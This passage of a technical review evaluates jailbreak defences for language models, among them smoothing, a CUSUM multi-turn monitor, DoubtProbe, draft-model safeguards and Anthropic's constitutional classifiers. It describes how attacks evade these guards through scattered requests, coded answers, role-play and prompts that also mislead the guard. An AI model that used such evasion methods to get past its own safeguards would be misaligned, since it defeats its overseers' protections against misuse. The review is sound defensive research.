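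The first is self-denoised smoothing, from *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024). The software hides a random share of the words in each copy, and the target model fills the gaps before it answers. If more than 60% are hidden, the software deletes the gaps instead, because the model would have to guess too much.

This method also has a guarantee, but it covers only text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, when an attacker replaces a limited share of the words. For jailbreaks, Ji, Hou and colleagues had only experimental evidence. When PAIR attacked Vicuna-13B directly, the undefended model refused 28% of the time. With self-denoised smoothing it refused 58% to 68% of the time, depending on how many words the software hid, compared with 42% to 56% with SmoothLLM.

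Pratap and colleagues expected the method to fail on semantic jailbreaks because a model can often reconstruct a missing word from its context. For example, if the software hides the word "chemist" in a role-play about a chemist who answers every question, the model may be able to restore it from the rest of the story. They hid 30% of the words and used seven copies. The average ASR fell to 10.66%, the lowest for any defence in the audit. Of the two most vulnerable models, IBM's Granite 4.1 fell from 56% to 28%, but Phi-4 rose from 24% to 36%.

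The second method, semantic smoothing, rewrites the whole prompt. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, used seven kinds of rewriting:

- correcting the spelling
- changing the verb tense
- substituting synonyms
- translating
- summarizing
- paraphrasing
- changing the layout

A small trained network chooses which kinds of change to apply to each prompt. It tends to choose light changes such as spelling correction for harmless prompts, and summaries or a new layout for attacks.

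According to the audit, rewriting a prompt cannot stop a semantic jailbreak, because the attack lies in the prompt's meaning, which rewriting preserves. This is partly right, but a jailbreak often combines a harmful request with a story that makes it seem acceptable. A summary can drop much of the story and keep the request, which the target model may then refuse. Ji, Hou and colleagues say this is why summaries work well against PAIR.

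Their results on Vicuna-13B support it:

| Defence | PAIR prompts written for the undefended model | PAIR attacking the defended model | Score for following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 46.8 |
| SmoothLLM, swapping characters | 46% | 48% | 18.7 |
| Erase-and-Check | 10% | 28% | 22.9 |
| Semantic smoothing with the trained network | 20% | 34% | 44.2 |

The first column probably exaggerates the benefit, because all the prompts in it had already worked once. When a model samples its answers at random, some of those prompts would fail on a second try even with no defence. The second column avoids this problem and still shows a large reduction. Semantic smoothing also preserved most of the model's instruction-following score, whereas Erase-and-Check halved it.

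With seven rewritten copies per prompt, Pratap and colleagues measured an average ASR of 16.00%, slightly above the undefended rate. Their stated configuration does not mention the trained network used in the 2024 paper. In that paper, PAIR's success rate against the defended Vicuna was 34% with the network and 58% when rewrites were chosen at random. The target models and attack prompts also differed, so the audit does not contradict the earlier result, but it does show that the result cannot be assumed to carry over to long role-plays from the internet.

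Semantic smoothing also did poorly against encoded attacks on models that accept images and text. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested it using only summaries as the copies and found that adding more copies did not help. The combined attacks still succeeded 81% of the time with five copies and 83% with ten.

Even a unanimous vote supports only a limited statistical claim. If all N copies get the same verdict, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the probability of that verdict is 0.025^(1/N). This is 0.48 for five copies and 0.59 for seven, so at least six copies have to agree before we can be confident that most random rewrites of the prompt would get the same verdict. This result applies only to further rewrites of the same prompt, not to how the defence would handle a different attack.

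### How much of the difference is chance

The table gives the audit's ASR for single prompts, in per cent. For Erase-and-Check and the perplexity filter, the figures combine several settings.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-denoised smoothing | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
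| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 | 11.53 |

Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without a defence, so no defence could improve on their results. The evidence about protection comes entirely from Phi-4 and Granite, where 80 attacks succeeded.

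The last column happens to provide a check on the others. The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records (100 prompts on six models at five thresholds), so every prompt passed through unchanged and the ASR should match the undefended column. Instead, it was 13 percentage points lower on Phi-4 and five points higher on Gemma.

A separate heuristic may also have caused part of the fall. Pratap and colleagues report that it filtered 803 of the 3,000 records, but do not explain how it worked. It might have stopped some successful attacks on Phi-4, but it could hardly have created new ones on Gemma. Erase-and-Check should pass or block a prompt without changing it, yet DeepSeek's ASR rose from zero to 11% under this defence. Random variation or an unrecorded difference in the set-up must account for at least some of these changes.

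This weakens the audit's claim that defences can make a model less safe. Its main example is the 14-point rise on Phi-4 with SmoothLLM, which the auditors call statistically significant (χ² = 4.58, p ≈ 0.03). The same test gives a higher χ² of 5.85 for the perplexity detector, which never fired, if its 11% is treated as 11 successes out of 100. The audit made 30 comparisons between a defended and an undefended model without adjusting for their number, so one or two results at that level could easily arise by chance.

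Pratap and colleagues also point out that the ASR was above the undefended rate in 11 of the 30 comparisons. Seven of these involve models whose undefended ASR was zero, so any change had to be an increase. For Phi-4 and Granite, whose ASR could move in either direction, it rose in four comparisons and fell in six.

Other experiments show how unstable a single run can be. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 plain harmful requests to four open-weight models, using five random seeds (the numbers that start the random sampling). At a temperature of 1, which makes sampling fairly random, the verdict changed with the seed for 13% to 24% of requests, depending on the model. The ASR would vary less, because some requests switch from refusal to compliance while others switch the other way. Even at a temperature of zero, the verdict changed for 5% to 12% of requests, partly because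 the judge was inconsistent.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, 100 times each, without any jailbreak. They used a temperature of 0.8, which they report is Ollama's default. A language-model judge found at least one successful answer for half of the requests, although some of the answers it counted as successes were incoherent or off topic. A prompt with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. So a model that refused every prompt in the audit when asked once might answer one if the attacker kept asking.

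The largest change in the table, Granite's fall from 56% to 28% with self-denoised smoothing, is harder to attribute to chance. But 43 of the 600 runs with this defence ended in errors. The auditors' significance test uses 100 runs for Granite, so either none of the errors involved Granite or the failed runs were counted as safe. If they were counted as safe, the real improvement would be smaller.

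The audit therefore cannot rank the defences or establish that any of them does harm. But none of them came close to stopping these prompts on the two weaker models, and a reduction as large as the one Ji, Hou and colleagues measured on Vicuna would have stood out despite the noise. For single prompts, the choice of model mattered much more than the defence: four models had an ASR of zero without any defence, while Granite's never fell below 28%.

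The attackers also did not adapt to the defences, which makes any favourable results less reliable than the unfavourable ones, because a defence that fails against public prompts is unlikely to do better against an attacker who adapts to it.

### Monitors that add up evidence over turns

The defences above check one prompt at a time, so they can miss attacks that spread a harmful goal over several turns. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls these decomposition attacks. A sequential monitor reads the conversation so far after every turn and decides whether to stop it.

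The audit's monitor follows a design by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, who did not specify how to combine the evidence from different turns. Pratap and colleagues chose the cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for detecting a change in a process. The audit's results therefore apply to this particular version of the monitor.

Each turn i receives an increment ℓᵢ, the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the turn's harmfulness score would be in an attack with how probable it would be in an ordinary conversation. A score that is three times as probable in an attack adds log 3, or about 1.1, while a score that is more typical of ordinary conversations gives a negative number. The monitor keeps a running total G:

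Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ), with G₀ = 0

The monitor stops the conversation as soon as G reaches a threshold h. Two four-turn conversations with h = 3 illustrate the calculation:

| Turn | Increment, conversation A | Total, A | Increment, conversation B | Total, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

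The monitor stops conversation A at turn four, although no single turn comes near the threshold. It never stops conversation B. After B's second turn, the sum would be −0.1, but the rule resets it to zero. Without this reset, a user could build up a large negative total through a long harmless conversation, and a later attack would take longer to detect.

CUSUM detects a change as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms, under certain conditions. The increments must be negative on average in ordinary conversations and positive on average once an attack begins. If the scoring model rates every turn of an attack as harmless, the total stays near zero and the rule's optimality doesn't help. The version of the theorem that Pratap and colleagues cite is also asymptotic, so it describes long sequences, but their conversations had only four turns.

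The auditors ran 6,000 conversations, 1,000 with each model:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreak | 306 | 2,220 | 2,526 |
| No jailbreak | 523 | 2,951 | 3,474 |
| Total | 829 | 5,171 | 6,000 |

The monitor flagged 12.11% of the successful jailbreaks and 15.1% of the other conversations. Pratap and colleagues count the 523 alarms in the second group as false positives and conclude that the monitor did no better than chance.

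However, the second row seems to consist of failed attacks rather than harmless conversations, so an alarm there is not a mistake. If an alarm ended the conversation, some of these attacks may have failed because the monitor stopped them. If all 523 would otherwise have succeeded, the monitor would have flagged 829 of 3,049 dangerous conversations, or 27%. That is still poor, but more than twice the reported detection rate. The audit gives no false positive rate for ordinary users.

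The published figures also combine records scored in two ways, half by a keyword scorer and half by a language model. The keyword scorer would probably miss politely worded steps, so a reader cannot tell from the combined figures how well the language model did. Pratap and colleagues say the most important follow-up is to report results separately for each scorer.

Multi-turn attacks had an overall jailbreak rate of 42.10% with the monitor, compared with 13.33% for single prompts on undefended models. The two tests used different attacks, and the audit reports no multi-turn result without a monitor, so the difference does not measure the monitor's effect. But it suggests that resistance to single prompts does not reliably predict resistance over several turns. DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 single prompts, but 75.7% of the multi-turn attacks on it succeeded, compared with 5.0% for OLMo 3.1.

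CUSUM can work much better with other evidence. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to risk scores derived from the target's hidden states, which requires white-box access. When the total is close to the threshold, the system also predicts how the conversation might continue. It detected 88.7% of a set of multi-turn attacks against Qwen2.5-7B, with a 7.9% false positive rate, and raised the alarm an average of 1.11 turns before the model complied.

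When Yan and colleagues tested the system without CUSUM, it detected more attacks (93.8%), but its false positive rate rose to 13.8%. The rule's main benefit in this system was to prevent alarms over a single odd turn. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses CUSUM similarly within a single prompt, adding up the language model's uncertainty from token to token and ignoring brief spikes.

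The conditions for SafeDream were more favourable than those in the audit. Its training and test attacks came from the same dataset, so the detector had seen many similar conversations. GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations on the same topics as the attacks. This prevents the detector from relying on topic but may let it rely on differences in style. The attacks also came from existing datasets, so none had been adapted to the monitor.

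## Checking a prompt's intent and likely answer: DoubtProbe and draft models

Defences that vote over altered copies run the target model several times for each request. Two defences from 2026 use the extra computation for other model calls instead. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a prompt, rebuilds it from the summary and checks whether anything was lost. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026), a very small language model answers the prompt, and a guard checks those answers before the target runs. Both methods treat the target as a black box, so a firm that rents its model could use either.

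### DoubtProbe's threat model

The attacker has black-box access to the defended system and sees no part of an answer before the verdict. The defender has only the incoming prompt and the results of its own analysis. It does not have the target's activations, or the earlier turns and account records that an application builder would normally have. The paper covers text that a user types, not images, retrieved documents or tools.

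The software sends the prompt to the target and to DoubtProbe at the same time and holds back the target's answer until DoubtProbe has checked the prompt. If DoubtProbe flags the prompt, the software stops the target, discards its text and returns a refusal. DoubtProbe never inspects the withheld answer, even if the target has already finished it.

### From prompt to summary and back

DoubtProbe makes four calls to a general language model, each with different instructions:

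1. The structurer turns the prompt into a summary with fixed fields. They cover the type of task, the goal, each block of text, code, data or constraints, and any procedure for encoding or assembling content. Its instructions forbid it to judge safety.
2. The reconstructor rewrites the request from the summary alone, without the original.
3. The comparator receives the original, the summary and the reconstruction. It ignores safety and objects if the reconstruction has lost content, constraints, assembly steps or much of the detail.
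4. The semantic auditor objects if the original clearly asks for practical help with harmful wrongdoing.

The first three calls make up structural verification. An objection from either the comparator or the auditor is enough to block the prompt.

Yin and colleagues observe that many jailbreaks keep the harmful goal but scatter it, for example across the parts of a programming task. A summary may record only "complete this code", so the reconstructor cannot restore the scattered pieces. Their proposition is that if two prompts have the same summary, f(Q₁) = f(Q₂), but differ in an important detail, no method that works from the summary alone can reproduce the right detail for both. But this is true of any summary, so it does not show that jailbreaks lose more detail than harmless prompts do.

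A harmless but oddly framed request can be refused if the structurer's summary leaves out a detail. Suppose a user writes, "You are the computer of a lost starship. In five log entries whose first letters spell BREAD, teach the captain to bake a loaf." If the summary records the role, the lesson, the five entries and the acrostic, the reconstruction includes them all, the comparator passes it, and the auditor classifies the request as harmless. But if the summary omits the acrostic, the reconstruction becomes a request for five log entries about bread. The comparator then flags the missing constraint and the user gets a refusal, because the auditor's favourable verdict cannot overrule the comparator.

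One of the paper's successes raises the same concern: the comparator blocked a programming-style jailbreak because the reconstruction mentioned three blocks of code but left out their contents. A harmless request to complete three functions could lose the same detail, since the summary holds only a preview of each block. Neither set of harmless test prompts focuses on long code, so the false positive rate for programmers could be much higher than reported.

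The paper also describes the auditor in two ways. In the main text, the auditor reads only the original prompt, so it can run alongside structural verification. In the appendix, the auditor is also given the reconstruction and instructed to object if it hides a harmful goal. An auditor that needs the reconstruction can't start until the first two calls finish.

### What the extra calls add

Yin and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, as both the target and the guard. They compared DoubtProbe with nine other defences on 3,672 attack prompts, 805 ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark and 775 harmless prompts that look suspicious. One of those defences was *SelfDefend* (2024), in which a second "shadow" model examines the prompt while the target answers.

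The table gives percentages. The average ASR gives equal weight to nine groups of attacks, three of which have their own columns.

| Defence | Average ASR | Role-play | Rewritten by a language model | Programming-style | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 42.8 | 45.1 | 15.2 | 0.1 |
| *SelfDefend*, intent version | 8.7 | 37.4 | 15.9 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.8 | 32.8 | 22.0 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
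| DoubtProbe's auditor alone | 6.0 | 32.6 | 4.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Structural verification alone | 10.8 | 42.3 | 34.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Full DoubtProbe | 3.3 | 24.9 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

(The undefended 15.2% looks too low, because the five equal categories of programming-style prompts average 24%.)

The auditor alone is the most useful baseline because it is a single-pass guard built on the same model. It achieved most of the reduction in ASR by itself. Adding the other three calls nearly eliminated successful programming-style attacks but made no difference to the results for prompts that a language model had rewritten.

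They also raised the false positive rate from 1.3% to 1.9%. Among 100,000 requests that include 100 attacks like those in the test, the full system would prevent about three more successful attacks than the auditor alone and refuse about 600 more harmless requests. This estimate is rough because the difference in false positives comes from only nine or ten test prompts. The model that judged refusals agreed with human annotators 90% of the time, so its errors could easily explain a difference that small.

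On role-play prompts, the auditor alone left an ASR of 32.6%, and structural verification alone lowered the undefended rate by only half a point. If an objection from either one is enough to block a prompt, combining them should leave about 32.1%, yet the full system left 24.9%. The auditor may do better when it is also given the reconstruction, as in the appendix, or its verdicts may vary from run to run.

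The programming-style example has a similar problem. The paper presents it as a prompt that only structural verification catches, but in the detailed record, the auditor-only version also blocked it.

Several of the baselines also look faulty. In this test, Llama Guard 2 refused 71% of the AlpacaEval instructions and SmoothLLM refused 95%, but Cai and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 passed 98% of a harmless set drawn partly from AlpacaEval. DoubtProbe's large usability advantage over these two defences is therefore weak evidence in its favour.

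When Yin and colleagues replaced Qwen with Llama-3.1-70B, DoubtProbe reduced the average attack success rate from 38.7% to 4.4%. It refused 6.8% of the ordinary instructions and 2.3% of the suspicious-looking prompts. A filter that reacted mainly to alarming topics would show the opposite pattern. The refusal rate may be higher for ordinary instructions because they contain more details that a summary can lose.

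Most of the attacks that still succeeded used role-play prompts. A fluent prompt can remain intact after it is summarized, which leaves the decision to the auditor. The paper counts as a failure one request for ways to target undecided voters with AI-generated political messages. A campaign worker could reasonably ask this, and the auditor's short instruction about "harmful wrongdoing" has no rule for such cases.

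### Attackers who adapt, and the cost of four calls

Yin and colleagues also ran three attack programs that revise their prompts in response to the defended system's output, with 100 harmful goals each. A program that mutates jailbreak templates succeeded on 4% of the goals, PAIR on 10%, and a genetic search on 22%. The paper doesn't report how often these programs succeeded against the undefended model, so it is unknown how much the defense reduced their success rates.

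PAIR's result depends on the definition of success. It usually requires a score of 10 out of 10, which no attempt reached. Yin and colleagues counted a 9 as success after finding that answers with that score contained harmful content.

None of the programs specifically targets DoubtProbe's summary and reconstruction, so these tests do not cover a rule-aware attacker.

DoubtProbe runs while the target model is writing, so it added only about 5% to the response time. That estimate comes from five harmless and five harmful prompts, each run three times. Users see nothing until the verdict arrives, which matters for chatbots that normally display an answer word by word.

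Despite the small delay, the method adds considerable computation, because every request needs four additional calls to a model as large as the target, and three of them read the whole prompt. Blocked prompts also use some of the target's time. The paper reports neither token counts nor prices.

### A small model answers first

An answer can expose a harmful purpose that the prompt disguises. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a garbled prompt requests a fake news story meant to cause panic. Llama Guard 2 passed the prompt when given it alone but flagged it when also given the target model's answer.

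Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how much seeing the answer helps classifiers identify harmful exchanges. They trained five classifiers and scored them by average precision across all detection levels. Four scored 0.38 to 0.51 with the prompt alone and 0.65 to 0.71 with the answer added. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, rose from 0.05 to 0.89. All five had been trained with answers, which puts the prompt-only test at a disadvantage, but the gain is still large.

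Cai and colleagues get a substitute for the target's answer from a draft model, either OPT-125M or SmolLM-135M, which have about 125 and 135 million parameters. Their safeguard works as follows:

1. The draft model writes 20 answers to the prompt.
2. Llama Guard 2, with eight billion parameters, labels each pair of prompt and answer safe or unsafe. A refusal by the draft model also counts as a sign of harm.
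3. The software blocks the prompt if more than 15% of the drafts count against it. With 20 drafts, that means at least four.
4. If the prompt passes, the target answers it, with no further check on the output.

For the starship request, a model this small might produce muddled text about bread, but the guard would have little reason to flag it. Users never see the drafts, so their quality matters less than whether the guard flags them.

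The draft model does not have to produce an unsafe answer every time. If the guard flagged each draft independently with the same probability, the chance of blocking the prompt would be:

| Chance that the guard flags one draft | Chance that the software blocks the prompt |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 20% | 59% |
| 30% | 89% |

Drafts from the same model are not really independent, but the table shows why a partial effect can be enough. Cai and colleagues call any unsafe draft a strong sign of malicious intent, but at their chosen threshold they ignore up to three unsafe drafts.

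### How often a jailbreak affects both models

The safeguard relies on a small model also producing unsafe text when given a prompt written to jailbreak a large one. To test this, Cai and colleagues attacked Llama-3-70B, Qwen1.5-72B and Phi-3-medium with prompts for 50 harmful goals, then gave the prompts to six small models. They counted a jailbreak as transferring if Llama Guard 2 labelled both the large and small models' answers unsafe.

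Prompts from GCG, the suffix attack, transferred at rates of up to 88%. Prompts from a genetic search that assembles readable text transferred at rates of up to 53%, with most rates below 20%. Prompts about hacking and violence generally transferred better than those about fraud or drugs.

A low rate is hard to interpret. Under the paper's formula, a prompt that fails against the large model counts as a failure to transfer, so some of the low rates may reflect weak attacks. An average of 20% could mean that every prompt has a one-in-five chance of producing an unsafe draft. It could also mean that one prompt in five always produces unsafe drafts and the rest never do, in which case the safeguard would miss four-fifths of the attacks.

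The unsafe label is also a loose standard. In one example that the paper presents as a successful transfer, the prompt concerned a bot that spreads hate speech, and OPT-125M rambled about how big the bot would be and how often it would try to kill the speaker. That reply would not help anyone build the bot. It may still be useful to a guard, but it suggests that the drafts sometimes only reflect the prompt's alarming subject rather than predict what the target would write.

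Other studies show that models often respond differently to the same prompt. Mishra and colleagues gave 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and found 509 that drew a harmful answer from at least one model. Of these, 18 drew harmful answers from all seven models and 159 from only one. The prompts were mostly ordinary questions, plain harmful requests and prompt injections, so optimized jailbreaks might transfer more often.

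Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models. Transfer between models was most predictable for strong jailbreaks and for pairs of models that represent harmless prompts in similar ways. Less similar pairs gave mixed results. Angell and colleagues also increased transfer by training one model on another's answers to harmless questions. A defender might use the same method to build a better draft model, although they studied it only as a way to improve attacks.

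### Detection and delay with draft models

Cai and colleagues report the share of attack prompts that each guard missed, not an ASR. Compared with Llama Guard 2 given only the prompt, the safeguard with OPT-125M reduced misses by an average of 57% for the suffix attack and 7.7% for the genetic search. (They do not specify whether these are percentage points.) The drafts therefore helped most against gibberish suffixes, which a perplexity filter can often detect with little compute, and much less against readable prompts. Cai and colleagues also generated prompts with PAIR but left it out of the averages.

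On average, the safeguard had 17% fewer misses than Llama Guard 2 did when reading the target's real answer (standard deviation 45%). It was consistently better for Llama-3, but the wide spread suggests it did worse in some of the other tests.

On ordinary writing, reasoning and general-knowledge tasks, the safeguard had a false positive rate of 2%, the same as Llama Guard 2 on its own. The perplexity filter wrongly blocked 12%. In the appendix, however, accuracy on harmless prompts rises with the threshold and reaches 95% only at a threshold of 20%. The false positive rate at the 15% threshold used in the main test should therefore be at least 5%, rather than the reported 2%. The paper does not test harmless prompts with alarming wording.

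The safeguard took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to reject an attack, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for Llama Guard 2 checking only the prompt. Waiting for the target's answer took 8.8 seconds with Phi-3 and more than five minutes with Qwen1.5. These waits are so long that the 97% time saving reported for Llama-3 probably reflects a slow test set-up more than what a commercial service would save.

Harmless requests took 0.59% longer. This figure is low partly because the target models were slow; a 0.6-second check would add 12% to a five-second answer. The guard probably uses most of the computation, since it has about 60 times as many parameters as the draft model and must read 20 drafts. *SafeSpec* (2026) combines the safety check with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model proposes text and a large one verifies it, so the small model's work also speeds up the answer.

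### When the prompt misleads the guard

A prompt written to mislead the target may also mislead a guard that reads or answers it. Yin and colleagues reply that if a jailbreak causes the structurer to leave out the harmful part, the comparator can still detect the omission. But the comparator and the auditor both read the original prompt, so an attacker could try to influence either one directly. There is also no omission to detect when the summary of a fluent prompt leaves nothing out.

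The draft-model defence depends on the jailbreak also misleading the small model. A prompt that jailbreaks the target but produces harmless drafts would get past it. Cai and colleagues consider an attacker who optimizes for such a prompt, and argue that the models' different vocabularies make this difficult. They did not run such an attack, and their argument applies mainly to methods that use gradients. PAIR, for instance, needs neither gradients nor a shared vocabulary.

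The guard that reads the drafts can make mistakes too. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that adding a sentence of framing to an otherwise unchanged harmful answer could reverse up to 12% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts, but had almost no effect on gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that a filter much faster than the model it protects cannot solve the problem in general. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. A model with enough time can solve the puzzle and follow the harmful instruction inside, but a faster filter cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one. The result depends on a standard kind of cryptographic assumption and shows only that such models can exist, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge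 that the one in their proof is contrived.

The theorem still gives reason for caution about draft models, since OPT-125M has less than a five-hundredth of Llama-3-70B's parameters. The large model could interpret a hard prompt that the small one cannot. DoubtProbe is less prone to this problem because its guard is as large as the target. But Ball and colleagues point out that a filter as powerful as the model raises the question of how to align the filter. In DoubtProbe's main test, the guard and target were the same model, so they could share weaknesses.

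## Safeguards on deployed frontier models

DoubtProbe and the draft-model safeguard both judge a request from the text of the prompt. A developer that guards its own model has much more information. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described parts of its system, though outsiders can test only some of them.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two guard models that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that sets out permitted and restricted subjects. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow a model to explain the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted ones.

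The rules guide the production of training data:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software translates and paraphrases these texts and combines them with known types of jailbreak.
3. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks writes new attacks.
4. The researchers add harmless text from contractors and train the classifiers on the mixture.

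To cover a new danger, Anthropic can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks. The list of permitted subjects reduces false alarms because Anthropic uses it to generate harmless examples close to the boundary. Karne's experiments with Qwen3Guard showed what can happen without such examples.

One classifier reads the prompt, and another reads the answer and estimates after every token whether the complete text will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the software stops the answer. Users can therefore watch the answer appear word by word, which DoubtProbe does not allow.

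Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most requests in a domain. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody got answers to all ten CBRN test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One reported jailbreak at first seemed to succeed, but a software fault had released up to 128 tokens after the prototype's classifier flagged the answer.

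The prototype also refused many harmless requests. A later version raised refusals on ordinary Claude traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out of training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The 3,000 hours of attacks were on the prototype, while the small increase in refusals was measured on the later version, so these results don't show that one system could both withstand those attacks and rarely refuse harmless requests.

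### Reading the answer alongside the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes two weaknesses found in further tests. Some attacks scattered a request through a longer text so that the input classifier did not recognize it. Others got the model to answer in coded language, which the output classifier could not interpret without the prompt.

These attacks also made Claude Opus 4 less capable. It normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. A jailbreak can therefore get past the guard and still produce poor advice, although the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

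Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then the answer as it appears. A code word may mean nothing on its own, but the classifier can often use the prompt to work out what it stands for.

To compare the two designs, the researchers counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older, separate classifiers and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the separate classifiers, but the counts are small. At the separate classifiers' rate, 226,000 queries would yield about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in five.

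### Probes and the cost of checking everything

The exchange classifier took 50% more computation than the older pair of classifiers. To reduce this, Anthropic put a check that uses less computation in front of it. In the final system, this check is a linear probe on the target model's activations.

Training a probe for this job is harder than it sounds. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one later turns to weapons. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe to rate the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. The researchers instead weighted each token by how strongly the probe already considered it harmful:

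wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

Here zₜ is the probe's score at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens so that one odd word cannot trigger an alarm, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. With τ = 1, three tokens that score −2, 0 and 3 get weights of about 1%, 5% and 95%, so the harmless opening has almost no influence on training.

If the probe's score is high enough, the software sends the exchange to a larger classifier and combines the two scores:

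final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier together worked better on recorded jailbreaks than either did alone. They tended to make different mistakes, unlike the pairs of text guards in Karne's study, which missed many of the same requests.

Anthropic ran the system on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

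| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Production refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

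The saving in computation is large, but the gain in robustness is less certain because attackers may have found only one vulnerability in the final system by luck, and the target models and some of the questions changed between tests. Still, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours of testing, while attackers had found four for the separate classifiers.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* highlights a fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 classifiers. The separate classifiers in the new comparison refused 0.073%, so the design change accounts for a much smaller improvement. These rates include correct refusals, so they are not false positive rates.

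No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but according to a footnote, expert attackers outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. This is another reason for caution, because whether anyone wins a bounty depends partly on who takes part and how long they try.

A company that sells filters could copy the written rules and the synthetic data, but not the probe. Outside researchers cannot check the 0.05% figure because only Anthropic has the traffic.

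### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

The CBRN classifiers cover subjects that few users ask about. Cybersecurity is harder because programmers and network administrators need help every day with tasks that also interest attackers.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government restricted access to it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic restored access on July 1, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The security company F5 reports that the model returned with a new classifier that sends suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a programmer whose request triggers a false alarm may still get an answer. Anthropic found that the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of tests. This shows that the company fixed a known problem, but it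 is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks new attacks.

In a post from early July, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; malware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until better controls can limit access to known, legitimate users |
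| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding; installing patches; analysing logs; reverse-engineering malware | Allow, apart from false alarms |

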